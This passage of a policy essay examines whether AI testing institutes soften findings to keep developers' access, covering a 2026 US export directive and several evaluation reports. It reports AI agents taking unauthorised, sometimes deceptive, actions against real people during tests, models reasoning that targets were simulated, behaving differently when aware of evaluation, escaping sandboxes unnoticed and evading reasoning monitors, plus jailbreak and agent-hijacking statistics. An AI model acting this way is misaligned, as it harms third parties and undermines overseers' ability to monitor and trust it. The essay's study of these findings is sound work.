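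Their report found that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and were therefore less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. A footnote quoted one supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark but gave no argument for doing so, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). The report was confidential until a commission investigating the crisis subpoenaed it and posted it online.

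In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that he had found a great deal of the "weak form" of capture at the New York Fed, in which a regulator fails to enforce its rules strictly. He distinguished this from the "strong form", in which a regulator gives companies benefits they want, and said he had found no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. The officials he worked with were mostly hard-working and conscientious, but they valued consensus and feared speaking up.

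One of Beim's two explanations for supervisors' timidity towards banks was money. He believed that all bright mid-career supervisors had some hope of a better-paid job at a bank, which gave them a reason to want banks to think well of them.

The other was that supervisors needed the banks' help to understand the data they collected. Journalists had asked Beim why a regulator could not simply demand the information. He replied that it could, but that "there is a difference between information and insight". Around 1980, when he was building a business at Bankers Trust in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, the New York Fed sent a team to learn about them. Beim spent several hours explaining, but the officials left with only an elementary understanding. Supervisors needed bankers to explain, and in his experience confrontation "usually leads to delivering the facts but not more".

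Beim's evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's because he had no comparison group and his explanation about jobs was a belief about other people's motives. But his point about insight also applies to AI, because a law can more easily make a developer hand over documents than speak candidly.

In the model of publication, suppose a law secures 7 of the 10 units of value and the other 3 still depend on goodwill. The tester then has 27 to lose instead of 90. If the risk stayed at 0.1, the expected loss would be 2.7, and the tester would publish a finding worth 6. But the developer's engineers can become less helpful without breaking any law, so the risk of losing their help might be 0.3. The expected loss would then be 8.1, and the tester would again stay silent.

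Beim therefore wanted the New York Fed to hire independent-minded people and reward them for disagreeing, and he asked Congress to bar all regulators, for three years after leaving government, from working in the industry they had regulated. These remedies had little to do with access. Such a ban would do more harm at an AI institute, because some specialists might not leave the labs to join it if they could not go back.

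## The case that governments already have enough leverage

Some analysts of American policy think the US government can hurt a developer far more than a developer can hurt a government tester, so a "voluntary" request from Washington is hard to refuse. The argument about softening, by contrast, treats the developer as the stronger party because it can shut a tester out. The analysts worry more about officials who press companies without published rules than about companies that withhold their models.

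### Requests that are hard to refuse

Louise Marie Hurel makes this case in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The American government's early access to models is formally voluntary, Hurel writes, but "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Each developer negotiates separately with Washington, on terms that nobody else can see, so officials can press companies one at a time. Hurel calls this capture, but it is the reverse of regulatory capture because the state shapes what the company offers.

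Hurel doesn't object to governments testing models. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate models, but a published statute sets out its powers, whereas the American threshold for review is classified. Hurel thinks a published standard for the whole industry would make it politically easier for a company to resist pressure.

Developers may also hand over models partly because they hope to gain business. According to Hurel, early-access status with the government can protect a company against competitors and help it win public contracts.

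The law firm Ropes & Gray took a more cautious version of the same view in its analysis of Executive Order 14409. It said that voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard by which others judge a company, and that firms that stay out "may face informal pressure or reputational risk". The public also gets no chance to comment on the secret criteria. The firm predicted that pressure would build slowly and informally, but the Commerce Department acted much more directly ten days after Trump signed the order.

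### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

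The department's letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic gave a fuller explanation on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had reported that they could prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it had written code showing how to exploit one.

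Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its own much older Haiku 4.5. This account comes from a company defending its product, but officials published no technical case for outsiders to compare with it.

Anthropic says that US officials, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. Despite this cooperation, the company lost its best product three days after release. Another developer could conclude that early testing gains it nothing, or that it should offer the government more.

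### Whether a chat with a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security can send to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

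Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company that "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could reply that foreigners can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the same regulations exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though engineers can, with effort, recover the source code from it. It concludes that the directive's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". A writer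 for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, however, saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework".

Members of Congress called the directive "a significant new application" of export powers in their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June.

For Anthropic, the timing mattered more than the legal merits. The controls lasted 18 days, and courts usually need far longer to settle a new legal question. A legally doubtful power can still give a government strong leverage if a company loses its main product while waiting for a judgment.

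The directive was also a poor tool for getting a model tested. An export control can keep foreigners from using a model, but it can't compel a developer to hand one over before release. A company that could verify nationality could have kept selling to Americans. Officials gain access this way only if a company offers it to escape the threat of restrictions.

### What Anthropic offered

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, first relaxed the controls on 26 June. Named organisations and their foreign staff could use Mythos again, as could Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reported (Bove, 2026).

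Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. DW, citing Reuters, reported that Lutnick's letter listed commitments Anthropic had made, including to detect and address security risks proactively.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers:

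- expanded early access to the models and to their safeguards;
- Anthropic engineers to work beside them during the tests;
- computing power for government testing and research;
- its reports on misuse before it publishes them.

The list mixes new proposals with work Anthropic was already doing. It is still much more specific than the one well-known term of the 2024 agreement, and it is the best evidence for the view that the American government can get the access it wants without a statute. But these are promises, and Anthropic did not say what would happen if it broke one.

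Anthropic did not defend this approach. It said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Spencer Fane's title describes the settlement as a ceasefire.

### What other developers learned

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, by Gold for CNN, reported that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Sam Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

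A source told Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The directive therefore can't have started that cooperation, though it probably made refusal look riskier.

Officials then gained influence over who gets models early. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. CNBC cited two unnamed sources, and the White House called participation voluntary. If the report is right, officials can grant or refuse a valuable commercial advantage to both developers and their customers. In October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

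Meta was not part of the agreements CAISI announced in May, and in June it came under pressure to sign one. The government has less leverage over Meta where the company gives its models away. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the White House's review would apply only to closed models, and contrasted their makers with Meta and Nvidia. Officials could switch off Fable because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled, but they can't recall a model people have already downloaded. Export regulations also make an exception for widely disseminated software. The government would therefore have to act before an open-weight model is released, when it knows least about what the model can do.

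### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

Anthropic was already in another dispute with the government when the directive arrived. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its supply chain, after Anthropic refused to relax contractual limits on the military's use of Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The Pentagon had acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers security risks in government purchasing. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence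 its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Other technology companies saw a threat to themselves. Industry trade associations supported Anthropic in court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. The trade body CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

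On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

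The Pentagon case affects testers, although it was not about testing. A developer in a dispute with one department has good reason to please the others, and Hurel writes that a company with this label "has little leverage to refuse" a request for voluntary access. Anthropic made its June commitments while the court was considering its case. But the case is also evidence that government pressure can fail. Anthropic kept its contractual limits, lost Pentagon business as a result, and then took the government to court, so a developer may also refuse to share a model if it cares enough about the reason.

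### A tester with a political master

Developers who fear the state are less likely to punish a government tester for an unwelcome report. In the earlier model of the decision to publish, this fear has the same effect as a legal right of access, because it lowers the chance that the tester loses access. If that chance falls to 2%, the expected loss is 1.8, which is less than the finding's value of 6, so the tester publishes.

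But the tester's staff work for the same officials. Suppose a finding would embarrass those officials, perhaps because they have just praised the company or want its model for their own agencies. If the staff count the officials' displeasure as a loss of 5, the total expected loss is 6.8 and the tester stays silent again. Staff may also gain by publishing a weak finding as if it were serious, if officials want a reason to act against a company.

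CAISI is exposed to both pressures because it belongs to the department that issued the directive. Officials had reportedly already told it in June to pause its public reports. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If Anthropic described their view accurately, CAISI's researchers thought well of safeguards that had alarmed their department, which suggests some independence. But by 30 June the department needed a reason to lift the controls, and a favourable verdict gave it one. The public can't tell whether the researchers judged independently or served the department's needs, because the verdict appeared in a company's announcement without test results. There is no sign that CAISI exaggerated a finding to justify the directive, which officials issued after learning of Amazon's report.

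### Britain's exposure to American restrictions

British ministers have no comparable leverage over American developers. They can't use export law to switch off a model that runs in the United States, and losing British government contracts would hurt these companies much less than losing American ones. UK AISI needs the developer to agree to a test and, in practice, the American government not to object.

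In July, Byrne described American delays to British access. These could have affected British companies and agencies or the institute's testers, and the two groups had different experiences that summer.

The June directive mainly hurt users. Anthropic named UK AISI among those who had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, so the directive came too late to prevent that work. It covered any foreign national, which would have included British testers, so it may have interrupted follow-up tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's account, describes a test of Mythos 5 in July, so any interruption was fairly short.

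In September Anthropic extended the restrictions to the institute itself, withholding Mythos 5.1 from it while giving the model to comparable American organisations. IT Pro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had also released Claude 3 in 2024 before the institute could test it, so IT Pro's claim is true only of recent practice.

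Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, but the likely reason is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for American officials to test new models first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan. The White House wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. Anthropic had already mentioned "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access abroad when it announced Mythos 5.1.

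American limits therefore prevented the institute from getting early access to at least Mythos 5.1, and apparently to the models that both companies launched on 22 September. The request was not a complete ban, however. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out only days before Mythos 5.1, and the institute tested it before release, perhaps because American testers had already finished with it.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such cases. According to The Next Web's summary of the argument in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset and could see foreign safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The White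 House dropped its request within weeks, which weakens his prediction, but it could make the same request again before the next launch.

Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If the US government makes UK AISI wait, the better-equipped institute loses time with the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency also had no access to Mythos 5.1, though it had begun testing Mythos 5 that September after months of talks.

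A British tester that depends on both the developer and Washington for access could be more cautious than one that depends on the developer alone. In the earlier example, the finding is worth 6 and future access is worth 90. If publishing the finding creates a 5% chance that the developer ends access, the expected loss is 4.5, so the tester publishes. If there is also a separate 5% chance that Washington objects and ends access, the combined risk is 9.75% and the expected loss rises to almost 8.8, so the tester does not publish.

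Nothing public suggests that Washington made its September request because of what the institute had published. In August, the institute had reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions in its tests. Anthropic then withheld its next model, and the timing could raise suspicion that the report was the reason. But OpenAI had received the same criticism and still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra.

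## What the institutes' published findings show about their independence

Testers who soften their findings to keep their access would describe equally serious faults more gently for developers that grant access than for developers that don't. Both institutes have published findings about their partners, the developers that share unreleased models with them. CAISI has also published findings about Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. These developers differ from the partners in much more than consent, so the comparison is imperfect.

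### From unnamed models to named partners

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It found that every model it tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it did not name the models or their developers. Five months later, the institute still described the results only as tests of four models "from major companies".

The models were already on the market, so the institute did not need permission to test or name them. But that spring it was still seeking access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which gave it a reason not to single out any company. A new team unsure of its methods might have withheld the names even without that reason. The institute thought the science was too young for its tests to certify any system as safe, and readers could easily have mistaken a ranking of named models for certification.

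The joint British and American reports of late 2024 named the developers. The first, in November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. American testers used publicly known jailbreaks to get past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The second, in December, covered OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges that the American team set. The best comparison model solved 35%.

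The o1 report covered hacking, biology and software development, but had no section on safeguards like the one in the Claude report. Outsiders can't tell whether the testers ran out of time, thought safeguards were less urgent, or didn't have OpenAI's agreement to test them. The Claude report came out about four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report about two weeks after.

A finding about a model's abilities is weak evidence of independence, because the developer may welcome its publication. In April 2026, UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. These results worried governments, but they were also good publicity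 for the developer, which offered the model to cyber defenders.

Developers have more reason to dislike reports of failed safeguards or of misconduct by a model. CAISI found flaws of this kind in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but OpenAI quickly fixed them and described the work in its own announcement. An institute needs little courage to publish a fault that the developer has already fixed and is willing to discuss.

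### Gaps in the tests of GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Some of the less flattering facts about partners concern tests that UK AISI could not finish. In July 2026, Maynard cited as examples the unverified final configuration of GPT-5.5 and the interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Customers have reason to be wary if they learn that outside testers never checked a model's finished safeguards, so a tester that wanted to please the developer would describe such gaps vaguely. The institutes published these gaps anyway, which is modest evidence that they don't soften their findings. But even a frank tester may have little to report if it had too little time to test.

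METR, the private testing organisation, also had limited evidence about Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and on a more open-ended research task. In a summary published on the day of release, METR (2026) reported that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, and based this judgement partly on "a small amount" of extra information from Anthropic.

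The public often learns about outside tests from the developer's system card, and the developer may have a say in the wording. Anthropic gave METR access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. According to METR (2026), METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the version in the system card. Much less is public about how the institutes' own findings enter system cards. If developers can edit those findings in the same way, system cards are unlikely to contain the testers' frankest opinions.

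### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI needs no consent to test an open-weight model, and its report on the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 was much sharper than anything it has published about a partner. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

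| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94%; the American models answered 8% |
| Hijacking of agents by malicious instructions | Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey |
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
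| Cost at similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |
| Inaccurate narratives of the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick introduced the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent became public the same month. No cabinet member called that product dangerous, and OpenAI presented the work as a success for its partnership with the government.

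The need for developers' consent is probably not the main reason for this pattern, although softening findings to keep that consent would produce the same one. By CAISI's figures, DeepSeek's model complied with malicious requests far more often than the American models did. Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, while NIST's description of its duty to assess American systems does not mention publication. CAISI would still have published more about China even if the law had required every American developer to hand over its models.

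In summer 2026, CAISI published its assessment of a Chinese model from Z.ai after officials had reportedly told it to pause its public reports. This fits the same explanation, since the priorities officials set for CAISI could account for both its silence about American models and its frankness about Chinese ones.

Even so, the report could have been harder on the American models. They answered about one in twelve malicious requests under a common jailbreak, but NIST gave that figure only as a contrast with DeepSeek's. A better test of whether CAISI softens its findings about its partners would compare them with an American developer that gives it no access. Meta would have been a candidate, because CAISI's announcements mention no agreement with it.

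### The test incident of July 2026

The strongest evidence that institutes don't soften their findings comes from Britain. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system on which staff were testing AI agents' hacking skills. Some of the agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, in some cases trying to deceive them. Staff stopped the tests within an hour and later found no evidence of real-world harm.

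AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, named the two developers whose models took unauthorised actions and gave a count for each. Staff ran one exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 such actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Staff reported none by the other five models.

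UK AISI also criticised its own testing. Staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. They had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But UK AISI reported that the agent misbehaved in some runs even with correct instructions, and it did not excuse the model because of its own mistakes.

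The report is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, for two reasons. First, UK AISI could hardly have kept the whole matter private. Outsiders already knew part of the story, because the agents had contacted members of the public and someone had refused to approve malicious code that an agent had submitted. UK AISI also had to warn GitHub, the code-hosting company whose platform the agents had used. Second, under the publish-or-stay-silent model, even a timid tester reports its most serious findings.

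UK AISI could have withheld the companies' names in August 2026 by referring only to "two frontier models" and citing security or commercial sensitivity. In 2024 it had published harsh results without naming the developers.

### The October follow-up

Six UK AISI researchers investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, though a tester that wanted to protect its access could have stopped without doing so. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 23 October.

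The researchers replayed the incident in simulation, so the models' actions could not affect real people. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it often replied that continuing would harm real people.

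Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often carried on in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

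Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning that models used to conclude that their target was simulated. Mythos 5 used such reasoning more than any other model tested.

These findings are better evidence of independence than the incident report. UK AISI had already disclosed the emergency, but outsiders would not have noticed if a study of the model's reasoning had never appeared. The findings were also only moderately serious, the kind that a tester worried about access would be most tempted to leave out. The researchers named a partner's product in the title. They also advised other testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation, and this advice makes it harder for developers to dismiss such results.

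The study's timing also suggests independence. The institute published it less than two weeks after news that the White House had dropped its request to keep new American models from British testers. A cautious institute would have had good reason to wait until its access was secure.

Anthropic's cooperation complicates this reading. The company discussed findings with UK AISI throughout, and agreed that a few researchers on each side could study the full transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones. It also published its own analysis, and had already written about models reasoning their way to a convenient conclusion after an earlier incident of its own. UK AISI therefore risked less by criticising Mythos 5 than it would have by exposing a fault that Anthropic denied.

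Newer Anthropic models behaved better in the tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed over whether to credit improved training, the explanation more flattering to Anthropic, or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this awareness might explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. If so, the model's better score doesn't entirely reflect better conduct.

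The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Without this explanation, a reader might have suspected that UK AISI was sparing OpenAI's newest model. The researchers did include it in a second evaluation, which tested eight models across 100 simulated scenarios.

### The December report on monitoring

UK AISI's next critical report drew on its privileged access. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used pre-release tests of models to examine how easily a monitor could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute's summary for general readers, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that developers can't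 yet guarantee how their systems will behave.

The researchers again named partners' products. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning learns less from it as the model becomes able to do more without writing.

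The researchers also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there.

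The higher figure is the right one for judging what the model can do when it tries. But a tester who wanted to spare Anthropic could have led with the lower figure and defended it as a fair description of how the model behaved.

The newest model in the study appears only under the code name DERWENT, and UK AISI did not disclose who made it. The developer may not have released the model yet, or may have set stricter terms than Anthropic and OpenAI did. The model escaped unnoticed in 32% of the attempts it carried out. UK AISI could have left it out of the study, but using a code name let readers see the result and know that the model's identity was being withheld.

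UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, so Anthropic was still sharing unreleased models on generous terms in the same autumn that the institute published its findings about Mythos 5. Anthropic may have agreed to that test before 23 October, but there is no public sign that it punished the institute for publishing them.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR relies on consent at least as heavily as the institutes do, and it can't count on ministers to defend its access. It has nevertheless criticised Anthropic repeatedly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly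 because of evidence that had emerged after the report.

Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

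On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

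Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the real figure might be higher, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was arithmetically defensible, but more reassuring than the private one.

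Readers of METR's assessment also got only part of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material could speed up rival developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

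METR's terms with Anthropic varied within one autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text.

| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's power over the text | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit | METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text |
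| Review of the section on misalignment, October | Veto or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its feedback but kept every conclusion |
| Assessment of the pace of research, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic used its powers most in November, when they were narrower than in October. An unused veto may still influence a tester who knows about it, so the October review can't prove that the veto had no effect. But METR disclosed the veto, so readers could take it into account.

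In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could make in public. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. METR published a conclusion the company had reason to dislike, but the company decided how much of the supporting evidence outsiders could check.

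METR's experience shows that a tester can criticise a developer and then receive better access, but not that this is normal. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, outside evaluations usually happen because a company has opted in or paid for them. A company that expects to retaliate against criticism is unlikely to invite METR. METR's reputation also depends on its bluntness, so it may gain more from publishing than a government institute does.

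### What else could explain the record

UK AISI has two roles that can conflict. In 2024 it described itself both as an independent check on companies' claims and as a "constructive partner" that helps them improve their safeguards. A partner has good reasons to report a flaw privately and wait for a fix before publishing, and these habits would continue even if the law required developers to give access.

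Government secrecy may also make published reports look milder than the institutes' real findings, even if staff soften nothing, because the most alarming tests are often the most sensitive.

After the July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If fewer results on partners' models appeared that autumn, the pause would be a more likely cause than fear of losing access to them.

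The largest problem is that most results have not been published. UK AISI had tested 16 models by the end of its first year, but as of October 2024 it had reported results for only four. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and its published reports cover a small share of them. Some of the unpublished results may have been too dull to write up, too sensitive to release, or too awkward for a partner.

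Critical reports can't settle whether the institutes are independent, however many there are, because the institutes choose which tests to publish. UK AISI's reports of August, October and December 2026 do show that an institute can publish findings that embarrass a developer whose consent it relies on. But it could still be quietly dropping other awkward findings.

In those three reports, the main criticisms of named companies' models concern Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both publicised their own models' failures. An institute might be more cautious about criticising a partner that takes criticism badly.

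### Evidence that would settle the question

The institutes could disclose the publication clauses in their agreements with developers. Outsiders would then know whether a developer can veto, redact or delay a report, or only comment on it. They could also compare developers' terms, and perhaps learn why UK AISI named Anthropic but used a code name for the maker of DERWENT. These clauses contain no trade secrets about models. METR has disclosed such terms at the top of its reports without losing its access to Anthropic.

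Publication terms would not reveal what an institute's staff removed before the developer saw the text. To learn that, outsiders would need a history of drafts, or at least an auditor who could read one. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, for example, it published its original review beside an updated one and explained the differences, so readers could see how its opinion changed once Anthropic planned to revise the report. If an institute's drafts contained dangerous details, it could give them in confidence to a parliamentary committee or an inspector. The tester would have to keep these records itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence.

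A register of all tests would include those that nobody wrote up, for which no drafts exist. For each test, it could record when the model arrived, its version, what the staff planned to run, what they ran and whether they published the results. If they did not publish, it could give a broad reason, such as national security, the developer's confidentiality or lack of time. UK AISI already gives its exercises code names, so it could list the test of an unreleased model under a code name and add the company's name after launch.

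A register would let researchers compare how often an institute publishes similarly serious findings about open-weight models and about partners' closed models, which the published reports don't allow. Suppose staff rated each finding's seriousness before anyone decided whether to publish it, and the institute published 8 of 10 moderately serious findings about open-weight models but only 3 of 10 about partners' closed models. If publication were unrelated to the type of model, a gap at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time.

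With half as many findings, the comparison would be much weaker. If the institute published 4 of 5 findings about open-weight models and 2 of 5 about closed ones, chance alone would produce such a gap about 26% of the time. UK AISI tested around 15 models a year in its first two years, and at that pace a useful register might take several years to build. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of consent from that of nationality, by comparing findings about American open-weight models with those about American closed ones.

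## A legal right to test models before release

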